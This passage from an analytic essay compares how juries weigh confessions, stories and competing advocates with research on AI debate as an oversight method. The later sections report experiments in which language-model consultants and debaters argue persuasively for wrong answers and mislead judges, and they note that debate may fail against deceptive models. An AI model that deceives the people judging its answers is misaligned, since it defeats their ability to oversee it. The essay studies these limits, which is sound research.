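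Garrett's follow-up, *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*, describes a second group of false confessions, all but two of which included details that matched the crime scene. He recommends recording every interrogation in full, as do Kassin and colleagues (2025) in their review of research on police-induced confessions. A full recording would let a fact-finder check whether the suspect or the police first mentioned each detail.

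### Explaining away the DNA

Deskovic's jurors had strong evidence that he was innocent, because DNA tests before the trial had excluded him. The prosecutor suggested that the victim had had sex with someone else shortly before the attack, but neither side had investigated this or tested anyone's DNA to check it.

Sara Appleby and Saul Kassin studied this kind of argument in *When Self-Report Trumps Science* (2016). In a series of experiments, they gave mock jurors a case and varied whether the defendant had confessed and whether the DNA implicated or excluded him. The DNA generally had more influence than the confession, so people were reluctant to convict a man it excluded, even if he had confessed. They became more willing when the prosecutor offered a theory of how he could be guilty despite the DNA, such as that it came from an earlier sexual partner of the victim.

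People in these experiments noticed that the confession conflicted with the DNA, and they took the conflict seriously until someone supplied a story that removed it. Some invented figures show what they might have overlooked. Suppose there was a 10% chance both that the victim had a recent partner and that the killer left no DNA. The chance of a test excluding Deskovic was then 10% if he was guilty and close to 100% if he was innocent. Under this theory the result no longer rules out guilt, but the likelihood ratio is still about 10 in favour of innocence. A juror who asks only whether the prosecution's story explains the DNA will treat the result as neutral.

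It is impossible to know whether this reasoning decided the Deskovic verdict, but his was not the only such case. In the second group of confessions, juries or judges convicted nine people even though DNA tests at the time had excluded them. Garrett reports that even after later tests, courts sometimes refused at first to overturn a conviction because the confession seemed so reliable.

### Griffin's argument and the Jensen letter

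Griffin thinks trials encourage this kind of repair. The rules of evidence leave gaps, and jurors fill them from familiar stories, in which every detail matters and events reach a proper ending. She repeats an example from the lawyer Alan Dershowitz about a man who insured his business partner's life shortly before the partner's murder. In a thriller, the policy would show that he was the killer, but real business partners often insure each other. Advocates also leave out facts that complicate their stories. At the trial of Leslie McGee, a Chicago teenager accused of shooting a cab driver, neither side told the jury about her earlier sexual relationship with him. The defence feared the relationship would suggest premeditation, and the prosecution feared it would contradict her confession.

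A missing fact of this kind could make both stories at a trial misleading, however carefully jurors compare them. But Griffin regards stories as unavoidable and sometimes revealing, and she does not want to ban them. She is concerned about close cases, where a familiar plot can override doubts that are better grounded in the evidence.

Her main example is the 2008 trial of Mark Jensen, whose wife Julie had left the letter naming him as the first suspect. The jurors were divided in an early vote. One thought the letter made no sense, and another said that they were not psychologists and could not judge whether Julie was suicidal. The jurors still came to see the letter as the most important evidence, and the last holdout voted to convict after rereading it. Jurors also disliked Jensen's coldness and his use of pornography. The court had admitted the pornography partly to show that he was tormenting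 Julie by leaving it around the house, but it seems to have turned jurors against him more generally.

In 2010, a Wisconsin appeals court ruled that any error in admitting the letter was harmless because other testimony established the same basic facts. Griffin objects to such rulings for the same reason as Glöckner and Engel, and adds that appeal judges cannot accurately imagine how the trial would have gone without the letter.

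Wisconsin eventually held that trial. Federal courts ruled that admitting the letter had not been a harmless error, and Court TV's *Mark Jensen found guilty of killing his wife … again* reports that an appellate court overturned the conviction because the jury should not have heard the letter. In 2017 a Kenosha County judge decided that the letter was admissible after all and restored the conviction without a new trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Julie Jensen murder*. An appeals court reversed that decision, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the reversal in March 2021.

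The retrial, in early 2023, lasted three weeks. WTMJ's *Mark Jensen faces sentencing again for wife Julie's murder* (2023) reports that the prosecution concentrated on Jensen's emails to the woman he was having an affair with and his internet searches about poisoning. The defence again argued suicide. The jury convicted him on 1 February after deliberating for a little over six hours, compared with about 30 hours in 2008, as TMJ4 reports. The judge again sentenced him to life without parole.

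A jury could therefore convict without the letter. This weakens the suspicion that a dramatic document had made up for an otherwise inadequate case, and it gives some support to the state court's view in 2010. But the first jury might not have convicted without the letter, since the jurors were divided and the letter persuaded the last holdout.

Several witnesses testified that Julie had feared her husband was trying to kill her or make her look insane, so the second jury still heard the central idea of her letter from them. The woman from the affair, who had since married and divorced Jensen, also testified at the retrial, and Courthouse News reported that she did so for the state. The quicker verdict might reflect stronger testimony, a simpler presentation or a different group of jurors. It makes his guilt look more certain, but two juries can make the same mistake when they hear much of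 the same evidence.

### Changing what judges tell jurors

American judges often tell jurors to ignore something they have heard, or to use it for only one purpose. Griffin thinks it is a fiction that jurors can do this, because they have already used the evidence to interpret other evidence. She describes an experiment from the 1950s in which mock jurors awarded $33,000 in damages against a defendant without insurance and $37,000 against one with insurance. When the judge told them to disregard the insurance, they awarded $46,000.

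She proposes that judges openly acknowledge what jurors have heard and let them discuss it, explain why they should limit its use, and give warnings before the evidence where possible. Each part of her proposal has some experimental support. In one experiment, mock jurors set evidence aside when they learned that it was unreliable, but not when they learned that the police had obtained it illegally. In another, fewer people convicted when they were warned about gruesome photographs before seeing them rather than afterwards.

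Griffin acknowledges contrary results, including an experiment in which a legal explanation made jurors rely more on a defendant's earlier convictions. Most of these experiments also measure whether jurors obey the judge rather than whether they reach the truth. Jurors who ignore reliable but inadmissible evidence are following the law but may become less accurate. With the Jensen letter, a judge could at least have explained that nobody could ask Julie what she meant or whether she was telling the truth, which concerns both fairness and reliability.

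A more direct approach is to make jurors consider a rival story. Jensen's lawyers asked the judge to tell jurors that if the evidence had two reasonable interpretations, they must choose the one consistent with innocence. The judge gave a shorter instruction to much the same effect, and the jury still convicted. Jurors can follow such an instruction and convict if they have already decided that the rival story is unreasonable, and a coherence shift would distort that judgment.

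Better jury instructions would also have done little to help Deskovic. A judge can warn jurors about evidence the judge knows is doubtful, but the trial judges in Garrett's cases thought the confessions were sound.

### Strength of evidence and agreement with judges

The main reply to these worries is that such cases are unusual and that verdicts mostly depend on the evidence. Christy Visher (1987) interviewed more than 300 jurors from sexual assault trials in Indianapolis and found that evidence such as injuries and weapons predicted their judgments much better than the characteristics of the victim or defendant did. Dennis Devine and colleagues (2001) reviewed 206 studies of juries and also found that the strength of the evidence had a large influence. Mock jurors usually convict more often when researchers add incriminating evidence, though Glöckner and Engel's participants ignored changes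 in the stated probabilities.

These findings count against the idea that a good storyteller can win almost any case, but they are less reassuring about close cases. Griffin cites a study by Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans in which juries that learned of a defendant's criminal record were more likely to convict when the other evidence was weak. Even if the evidence decides most trials, other influences can decide the close ones, where fact-finders most need to be careful.

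"Strength" also usually means how strong the evidence seems to people who have heard it. In field studies, the jurors or the judge often rate it, and jurors' ratings may reflect a coherence shift. Researchers avoid that problem in experiments by varying the evidence, but a false confession full of accurate details would count as strong evidence in either kind of study. Deskovic's jurors may have responded to the apparent strength of the case as the research predicts.

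The other part of the reply is that judges and juries mostly agree, as the figures Spencer used show. The 1950s figure comes from Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966), which covered 3,576 criminal trials. When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. It acquitted a defendant the judge would have convicted in 18% of completed trials, and convicted against the judge's view in only 2%. Eisenberg and colleagues (2005), who studied the 2000–2001 trials, also found judges more willing than juries to convict, particularly when the evidence was middling.

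So jurors don't appear to convict many people whom an experienced lawyer would acquit. If stories often misled juries into convicting but left judges unmoved, the 2% should be larger. But we can't tell from the comparison who was right when the jury was more lenient. The jurors may have been too sympathetic, or they may have demanded stronger proof. Judges also sometimes know things that the jury does not, such as a defendant's criminal record.

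Agreement between judge and jury is even less informative when a false story persuades both. Judges heard challenges to almost all of the confessions in Garrett's study and admitted every challenged confession, often because it seemed reliable. A judge who heard the detectives describe Deskovic's knowledge of the crime might well have convicted him too, and a survey like Kalven and Zeisel's would have recorded this as agreement.

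## Competing advocates before human fact-finders

Jeffrey Deskovic had a defence lawyer, but the jury still accepted the prosecution's false story. Trials nevertheless rely on each side to expose the other's errors and omissions. Whether that works depends on what the opposing side knows, can prove and has had time to prepare.

### Why competition might bring out the truth

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that even an unsophisticated decision-maker will reach a fully informed decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Unsophisticated here means taking whatever the parties prove at face value, without wondering what they have left out.

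Suppose Owen admits he backed into Mara's shed, and a judge only has to decide what the shed was worth. The possible values are £0, £100, £200 and £300, and the true value is £100. Mara and Owen both have a surveyor's report. Each can choose which parts to show but cannot forge anything. The judge averages the values that nobody has ruled out.

1. Before anyone speaks, the judge's estimate is £150.
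2. Mara shows a page proving that the shed was worth at least £100. The judge rules out £0 and raises the estimate to £200. Mara has said nothing false, but the judge is now further from the truth.
3. Owen shows another page, proving that the shed was worth no more than £100. Only one value is left, and the judge awards £100.

If Owen had gone first, the judge's estimate would have dropped to £50, and Mara would have had a reason to show her page. Owen gains by proving the truth whenever the estimate is too high, and Mara gains by proving it whenever the estimate is too low, so the judge only has to understand the documents.

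A more sophisticated judge might not need Owen. If the judge knows that Mara has the whole report and wants a high figure, the judge can infer from "at least £100" that the figure is exactly £100, because Mara would have proved a higher one if she could. With competition, the judge doesn't need to make this inference, which people often fail to make.

The argument makes three assumptions, and trials often break them:

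- **The decision-maker can verify claims.** Parties may leave things out but cannot get away with saying something false. Deskovic's jury heard detectives say that he had volunteered secret details, and without a full recording his lawyer could not prove otherwise.
- **The parties' interests oppose each other.** Every mistake must then give one side a reason to correct it. Each side must also recognise which facts would help it. At Leslie McGee's trial, both sides hid her relationship with the driver because each feared it would hurt its own case. It could hardly have hurt both, so at least one side probably misjudged it.
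- **Each side has access to the relevant facts.** Owen could have won the fence dispute by pointing out which way the fence fell, but he never thought to look.

### Experiments with experts who know the answer

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested what happens without the first assumption. They had 324 people from undergraduate classes answer two-choice maths problems from an American university entrance test. Participants won 50 cents for each right answer and lost 50 cents for each wrong one. A control group worked alone.

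The other participants first heard from two "experts", fellow participants whom the experimenters had shown the right answer. One expert earned money whenever a participant got the problem right, and the other whenever a participant got it wrong. Participants knew this but did not know which expert was which. In the basic version, each expert could say only "a" or "b", and either could lie. In theory, participants should have ignored both experts.

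The experimenters then added penalties, checks or an exchange of reasons. The table shows some of the results as percentage-point differences in the experts' truthfulness, relative to competition alone, and in the participants' accuracy, relative to the control group.

| Added to competition | Experts' truthfulness | Participants' chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 | +56 |
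| $1 penalty for lying | +41 | +51 |
| Certain verification | no reliable change | +54 |
| 50% chance of verification | no reliable change | +23 |
| 50% chance of verification, with a $1 penalty if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Free exchange of reasons | no reliable change | +44 |

Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that competition also helps by itself, but their results support this mainly for problems on which both experts told the truth. Participants with two competing experts and no other safeguards were more accurate than the control group, but did not earn significantly more. When both experts told the truth, the chance of a right answer rose by 37 percentage points. On other problems, the estimated gain was 14 points and could have been due to chance.

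Participants seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed must be right. This rule was good because both experts lied about the same problem only twice. But it worked only because some experts told the truth when they were paid to mislead. If the hostile expert had always lied and the helpful one had always told the truth, they would have disagreed every time, and participants would have had to work out the answer themselves.

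It is more surprising that a $1 fine made experts about as honest as a $15 fine did, since an expert could earn as much as $5.50 by misleading a typical group of 11. Perhaps any fine makes people feel that lying is against the rules. That feeling might not deter a professional witness with much more at stake.

Verification meant that the experimenters replaced any false statement with the right answer before participants saw it. When verification was certain, participants always received the right answer, so we can learn little about competition from those results. Even then, participants got some problems wrong. Some told the experimenters afterwards that they had been bored, made a mistake or wanted to see what would happen.

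The exchange of reasons comes closest to a trial or an AI debate. Each expert had three turns to give reasons and reply to the other. The hostile expert lied every time, so participants always saw a true answer and a false one, each supported by arguments. They still did far better than the control group, presumably because they could check a good mathematical reason for themselves, which in effect restored the assumption that claims can be verified.

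However, Boudreau and McCubbins did not test a condition in which one expert gave reasons without an opponent. The helpful expert's explanation might have been enough on its own, and the opponent might even have made it less effective. Measuring what the opponent adds requires a comparison like the one between debate and consultancy.

Jurors may also be unable to check an expert's reasons. In a follow-up study, *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) found that competing testimony alone did not bring unsophisticated participants up to the level of sophisticated ones. "Unsophisticated" here means less able at the task, whereas Milgrom and Roberts meant naive about the parties' motives. Competition can make up for naivety, but it helps less if the listener cannot follow the proof.

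Research on scientific testimony has reached similar conclusions. In *Expert Evidence*, a summary of her work, the psychologist Margaret Kovera reports that cross-examination does not seem to make jurors better at noticing flawed methods. An opposing expert appears to make them more sceptical of expert evidence in general, partly because they come to see experts as hired guns. That scepticism protects jurors from bad experts but also makes them discount good ones. Haw (2012), in *Adversarial Economics in Antitrust Litigation*, describes a related problem in competition law, where hearing one economist on each side can make the field seem evenly split even if nearly all economists agree with one of them.

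### When a weak defence backfires

An advocate can also hurt their own side by making a weak case. In 2002, the psychologists Craig McKenzie, Susanna Lee and Karen Chen reported four experiments in which people heard one side of a dispute and then the other. When the second case was weak, people often became more confident in the first side after hearing it, even though other people who judged the weak case separately thought it gave some support to its own side. The stronger the first case was, the more likely a weak reply was to backfire.

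The adjustment model described earlier cannot easily explain this. If a juror is 70% confident of guilt and the defence case points towards innocence, the juror's confidence should fall, even if only slightly. McKenzie and colleagues suggested that people compare a case with a fairly demanding standard of how strong it ought to be. A simplified version is

new confidence in guilt = old confidence + w × (R − s)

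Here, s is the strength of the defence case, R is the strength the juror expects, and w is how much the difference between them matters. If w is 0.3, the juror expects a strength of 50, and the defence case has a strength of 30, confidence in guilt rises from 70% to 76%. If a stronger prosecution case leads the juror to expect a stronger defence, R rises and the same defence case increases confidence in guilt by more.

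This may be a reasonable way to treat an advocate. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) explains the effect as an inference about the speaker. A listener who expects an advocate to present the best available evidence can take a weak argument as a sign that there is nothing better. The sophisticated judge reasoned in much the same way, realising that Mara would have proved a higher value if she could.

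This does not mean that a defendant should offer no defence. Jurors who know that the other side has nothing to say are in a different position from people who have not yet heard it, and they might draw an even worse conclusion from silence. Hastie's comparison of a weak defence story with no defence story was closer to the defendant's choice, but it was inconclusive.

How strongly a weak defence suggests guilt also depends on how hard the lawyer looked for evidence. Suppose strong defence evidence exists for 70% of innocent defendants and 20% of guilty ones. If lawyers always find it, 30% of innocent defendants and 80% of guilty ones will have a weak defence, so a weak defence has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of guilt. If lawyers find the evidence only 30% of the time, 79% of innocent defendants and 94% of guilty ones will have a weak defence, and the ratio falls to about 1.2.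 Jurors who do not know that a lawyer was unprepared will treat a weak defence as much stronger evidence of guilt than it is.

### Philadelphia's murder defendants

Lawyers' preparation does vary this much in practice, and it can affect the outcome. Its effect is usually hard to measure because defendants with more money or easier cases may get different lawyers. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) studied 3,157 murder defendants charged in Philadelphia between 1994 and 2005. From 1993, the courts there assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, and judges appointed private lawyers for the others. The two groups were similar in age, neighbourhood and criminal record, as one would expect if the assignment was close to random.

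Many defendants later changed lawyers. Some hired their own, and conflicts of interest prevented the public defenders from taking others. Only 59.2% of those first assigned to the public defenders still had one at the formal arraignment, compared with 15.5% of the rest. The assignment therefore changed the type of lawyer for about 44% of defendants. Anderson and Heaton compared the groups as first assigned, then scaled up the difference. For life sentences, the calculation is

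(19.5% − 26.2%) ÷ (59.2% − 15.5%) = −15 percentage points

This assumes that the assignment affected sentences only by changing who represented the defendant. The next table gives their preferred estimates, which also adjust for differences between defendants and cases.

| Outcome | Average for defendants first assigned appointed lawyers | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower |
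| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years shorter |
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | no reliable difference |

The result for life sentences is the most convincing, because it was large and statistically significant with or without the adjustments. The result for murder convictions is less secure. The estimate was only 5 points before the adjustments and could have been due to chance. The adjusted estimate was barely significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

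Anderson and Heaton interviewed lawyers and judges to find out what the public defenders did differently. The public defenders earned a fixed salary and worked in pairs, with investigators and specialists in a defendant's background. Appointed lawyers received a flat $2,000 to prepare a case that went to trial, plus up to $400 a day in court, so they had little financial reason to prepare and some reason to go to trial. They also needed a judge's permission to pay for experts, which judges sometimes refused.

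Public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty than clients of appointed lawyers. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders spent more time winning their clients' trust and persuaded more of them to accept lesser charges. Some interviewees thought the appointed lawyers were at least as good in the courtroom. The study measures the combined effect of everything a defence lawyer does, and much of the benefit may have come from investigation and bargaining, so it offers little evidence about how much skilled storytelling can sway a jury.

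### Which outcomes were right?

Anderson and Heaton estimate that public defenders would have prevented 270 murder convictions among the 2,459 defendants whom appointed lawyers represented. Nobody knows how many of those 270 people had committed murder. The outcomes would have been more accurate overall only if fewer than half of them had, although someone who thinks convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one might prefer the change even if most were guilty.

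The random assignment does set a minimum for the overall error rate. Both groups should contain about the same share of murderers, so murder conviction rates of 56.5% and 45.5% cannot both match it. If the estimated 11-point gap is right, the error rates under the two kinds of lawyer must add up to at least 11%, whatever the true share is, and so average at least 5.5%. This counts both false convictions and failures to convict murderers. The real figure could be much higher, because these two kinds of error can cancel out in a conviction rate.

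This calculation concerns what actually happened. Both rates could still be correct in the legal sense, because a better-prepared lawyer may produce evidence that changes which verdict the law requires. Checking whether judge and jury agree would not reveal the problem either, since both hear the same lawyers.

### Skill on both sides and skill on one

Some skills mainly cancel out when both sides have them, as presenting evidence in story order did in Pennington and Hastie's experiment. Equal storytelling may keep one side from gaining an unfair advantage without helping the fact-finder reach the truth.

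Skill at finding evidence can do more, because the side that is right usually has more to find. Suppose strong evidence for the truth exists in 60% of disputes and, independently, strong but misleading evidence for the other side exists in 20%. A well-prepared lawyer always finds the strong evidence for their client if it exists, and a badly prepared one finds it half the time. If only one side produces strong evidence, that side wins. Otherwise, each side has an even chance of winning. The table shows how often the right side wins.

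| | Right side well prepared | Right side badly prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong side well prepared | 70% | 55% |
| Wrong side badly prepared | 75% | 60% |

Improving both lawyers raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. Improving only one raises accuracy when that lawyer's side is right and lowers it when that side is wrong. In a criminal court, a well-prepared prosecutor might regularly face a badly prepared defence lawyer. Guilty defendants would then get the right verdict 75% of the time and innocent ones only 55%. If 80% of defendants were guilty, overall accuracy would be 71%, slightly better than with two well-prepared lawyers, but the share of innocent defendants who were convicted would rise from 30% to 45%.

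Even equally skilled lawyers improve accuracy here only because evidence for the truth is more common than misleading evidence. If both were equally common, the right side would win half the time, however well the lawyers prepared.

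## Debater persuasiveness and judge accuracy, with and without an opponent

Researchers can run a test on AI debaters that would be impossible with lawyers. They can make both sides more persuasive, have them argue the same questions again, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. Khan and colleagues ran this test in 2024, and their results are the main evidence that persuasive debaters help a judge find the truth.

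Earlier experiments with human debaters had given mixed results. In two papers from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues ran longer debates, many between members of New York University's debate team, and these did help. But when GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy.

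Michael and colleagues also examined the cases with human speakers that judges got wrong. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 52% of these consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The researchers expected judges to be more accurate with more skilful debaters, who would miss less, and less accurate with more skilful consultants, who would hide more. Comparing people with GPT-4 gave some support for this, but the two differ in many ways besides skill. Khan and colleagues varied skill more directly.

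### Twenty debaters and a hidden story

Khan and colleagues took their questions from the same reading test, QuALITY, and again only the debaters could read the science-fiction stories. They kept questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly but that fewer than half of readers given 45 seconds had. The judge chose between the right answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had found most tempting.

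A debate lasted three rounds. In each round, the debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each, having seen what the other wrote in earlier rounds. A consultant had 300 words per round, so that the judge read about the same amount in both procedures. Debaters and consultants could quote the story, and a program labelled a quotation as verified if its words matched the text exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation. Judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

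To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write several versions of each argument. Another AI model, which like the judge had no access to the story, estimated how likely each version was to win the judge's vote, and only the highest-rated one went into the debate. Researchers call this best-of-N selection, where N is the number of versions. The second model was not given the right answers, so it selected arguments only for how convincing they were. Some debaters also revised their drafts after receiving a critique. Khan and colleagues combined these methods with four language models to produce 20 debaters of varying strength.

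The table gives judge accuracy with one of the most persuasive debaters, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts.

| Help available to the judge | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between an AI judge with no help and one with the text. The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 paid judges, who made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The 60% accuracy for judges with no help comes from a separate experiment, with 480 judgments on 24 other questions. Judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters between rounds.

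The judges' mistakes suggest that an opponent helps by supplying evidence the judge would otherwise miss. Khan and colleagues read every case that a human judge got wrong and found that a mistake could have more than one cause. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get a consultant arguing for the wrong answer to reveal the key evidence. When the consultant shows no contrary evidence, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing evidence. In 67% of the mistaken debates, however, the debater on the correct side had chosen poor quotations, often when the story contained a much better one.

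Judges' mistakes also seem to have been more systematic in consultancy than in debate. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of several judgments by the same AI judge, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points in debate but fell slightly in consultancy. Voting cancels random errors but not errors the judge makes every time. Combining several human judges' answers helped in both procedures, and raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. That is encouraging for group decisions, although each of these judges read a separately generated transcript, whereas jurors all hear the same trial.

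### Why a higher win rate need not mean higher accuracy

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If debaters A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, the formula predicts that

probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A) ÷ 400))

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament on 291 questions, with debaters arguing both sides of each question, and chose the ratings that best fitted the results. Only the difference between the ratings matters. In one match, a debater based on the older model GPT-3.5-Turbo won 18% of the time against one based on GPT-4-Turbo, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 260 points.

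They then gave each debater separate ratings for arguing the correct answer (E_C) and the incorrect one (E_I). When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the judge is right whenever the copy on the correct side wins, so

judge accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C) ÷ 400))

If the two ratings are equal, the judge is right 50% of the time. Accuracy is 64% if the debater's correct rating is 100 points higher, 76% if it is 200 points higher, and 91% if it is 400 points higher. The AI judge's 76% therefore corresponds to a gap of about 200 points.

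An improvement in skill that raises both ratings equally does not change judge accuracy. The table below compares a hypothetical debater with three improved versions. The fourth column shows how often each improved version would beat the original, averaged over both sides.

| Debater | Rating when correct | Rating when incorrect | Wins against the old version | Judge accuracy with two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
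| Old version | 100 | 0 | – | 64% |
| Both sides gain equally | 300 | 200 | 74% | 64% |
| Correct side gains more | 350 | 150 | 73% | 76% |
| Incorrect side gains more | 250 | 250 | 76% | 50% |

All three new versions are clearly more persuasive, and their win rates are almost the same. But one improves the judge's accuracy, one leaves it unchanged, and one reduces it to chance. For debaters, as for lawyers, skill at finding evidence should help the correct side more than confident delivery does.

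In the real tournament, the correct side gained more. Debaters with higher overall ratings also had a larger gap between their two ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Accuracy also rose with persuasiveness when two other AI models judged.

This supports the claim that persuasive debaters help a judge, at least on these questions. But it doesn't mean that a higher win rate always makes judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues recommend using win rate to improve debaters, partly because one can calculate it without knowing the right answers. Someone who followed this advice on questions with no known answers would see similar win rates in all three invented cases and could not tell whether accuracy was rising or falling.

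Human judges showed a similar pattern, though Khan and colleagues tested fewer debaters with them. The human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, than with GPT-4-Turbo. They were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, although AI judges had rated one 139 points above the other. People and AI judges evidently find different things persuasive, so a debater that improves by persuading AI judges may improve less with human judges.

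### Why accuracy fell in consultancy

Without an opponent, the judge simply decides whether to believe the consultant. Let c be how often the judge accepts a correct consultant's answer, and w how often the judge accepts an incorrect consultant's answer. If consultants are right half the time,

persuasiveness = (c + w) ÷ 2

judge accuracy = (c + 1 − w) ÷ 2

As in debate, accuracy here depends on the difference between the two sides, c − w. Khan and colleagues found that selecting more persuasive arguments raised w more than it raised c, so accuracy fell.

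Some of that fall is unavoidable. If a consultant's persuasiveness is 80%, accuracy cannot be higher than 70%, because even a judge who accepts every correct answer must also accept 60% of the incorrect ones. At 100% persuasiveness, accuracy is 50%, and Khan and colleagues included this point when they fitted some of their trend lines. Debate has no such ceiling, since two copies of a debater cannot both win the same debate.

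Their explanation for the fall is that AI models already argue well for correct answers, because developers train them to be honest and helpful. A consultant that almost always convinces the judge when it is correct has little room to improve there, so any further gain in persuasiveness must come mainly from arguing for incorrect answers. Choosing between many drafts also gives the model more chances to find a deceptive argument that works.

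Questioning by the judge can partly make up for the missing opponent. When Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to as many as six rounds, the AI judge became more accurate, and incorrect consultants became less persuasive. The judge may have been less inclined to agree with a consultant after asking more questions. Extra rounds did not help in debate, and the weaker AI judges became less accurate.

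### Quotations that the judge can trust

The correct side probably gained more in large part because a program checked the debaters' quotations. This gave judges something close to the verifiable evidence in Milgrom and Roberts's argument about competing parties. A debater could leave out an awkward passage, but the opponent could quote it, and neither could pass off an invented passage as verified. Stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotations, so choosing the most persuasive drafts tended to choose drafts with more evidence.

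Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates and consultancies in which the advocates could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. An advocate for the wrong answer can use arguments to misrepresent a passage or fill a gap in the story, while an advocate for the right answer often has passages that need little explanation.

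The main finding is that more persuasive debaters helped the judge, but this result suggests that persuasive prose itself helped the wrong side. Both can be true if persuasive debaters also choose better evidence, and if that matters more than their skill with words. Human judges also seem to have given evidence more weight, since 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

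Labelling quotations as verified or unverified helps only if the judge pays attention to the labels. With the first instructions that Khan and colleagues tried, the AI judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. It began to discount the unverified ones only after they explained the system more explicitly. An exact match also shows only that the words are in the story, not what they mean. Prosecution and defence built opposite stories around Julie Jensen's letter, although it was genuine.

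Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater arguing for the wrong answer "could simply create an alternative narrative in which their answer is correct". A judge who had never seen the story could not tell that this narrative was invented. Deskovic's jury similarly lacked a complete recording of his interviews when it had to decide whether the police had fed him details of the crime.

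They suggest that other subjects would need other kinds of check, such as simulations for mathematics or experimental results for physics. Such checks may be difficult when an answer depends on a large body of research, or on knowledge that a model learned in training and cannot trace to a source. Checking also gets harder when the judge lacks expertise rather than access to a text. In early trials of that kind, Khan and colleagues found that debate did not improve accuracy.

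### Debaters that are reluctant to lie

The debaters may also have been bad at arguing for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when arguing for the incorrect side, even when told not to. Such concessions make debate look more effective than it is. If the wrong side conceded in one debate out of five and the judge guessed in the others, accuracy would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, even though nobody had refuted a false argument.

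Khan and colleagues tried to address this problem. They used tempting wrong answers, which are easier to defend, gave both sides the same instructions, and judged changes to those instructions by win rate. If they had aimed for judge accuracy instead, the debaters might have conceded more often. They still list their models' tendency towards honesty as a limitation, and say that debate may not work with deceptive models.

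Reluctance to lie explains why there was a gap between the two sides better than it explains why the gap grew. A draft in which the model concedes is unpersuasive, so best-of-N selection should discard it, which would help the incorrect side more. This is roughly what seems to have happened in consultancy. But in debate the correct side gained more, which suggests that something else, such as better use of quotations, outweighed the effect of discarding concessions.

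A model's beliefs might also make a difference. A debater assigned the wrong answer is not lying if it believes that answer is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models 300 questions, repeating and rewording each question, and kept the 145 on which every model's position stayed consistent. They treated these positions as the models' beliefs.

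The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, in both debate and consultancy. But when another AI model compared pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's beliefs, especially for clarity and relevance. It is therefore unclear what persuaded the judge. The judge, also a language model, may have learned similar opinions from similar training and more readily accepted arguments that matched them. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's prior beliefs could have affected the outcome.

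The experiment's questions had no right answers, so it shows that the side debaters believe has an advantage, not that the true side does. The true side benefits only when the debaters' beliefs are correct. Suppose the side that both debaters believe wins 65% of the time. If they are right about 90% of questions, the judge will be right 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35, or 62%, of the time. If they are right about only 40% of questions, the judge will be right 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

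Khan and colleagues' debaters could read the story, and an AI judge that could also read it answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. Any advantage a debater gained from believing its answer would therefore usually have favored the correct answer. This would not hold for a question that most models get wrong in the same way.

### Advice from a single source

Jones and colleagues studied persuasion without an opponent in ordinary conversation. Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser in conversations of up to five minutes each. Unlike Khan and colleagues' judges, they started with their own opinions, and nobody told them that the adviser had an assigned answer to defend.

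Jones and colleagues expected true claims to be easier to argue for, but found only limited evidence of this. The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer when it differed from their own.

| Conversation | Adviser's answer true | Adviser's answer false | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser, the question participants felt least sure about (first experiment) | 76% | 82% | No |
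| AI adviser, the first conversation, on a question participants felt sure about (first two experiments) | 84% | 57% | Yes |
| AI adviser, a question participants felt sure about (fourth experiment) | 78% | 63% | Borderline |
| Human adviser, a question participants felt sure about (fourth experiment) | 65% | 33% | Yes |

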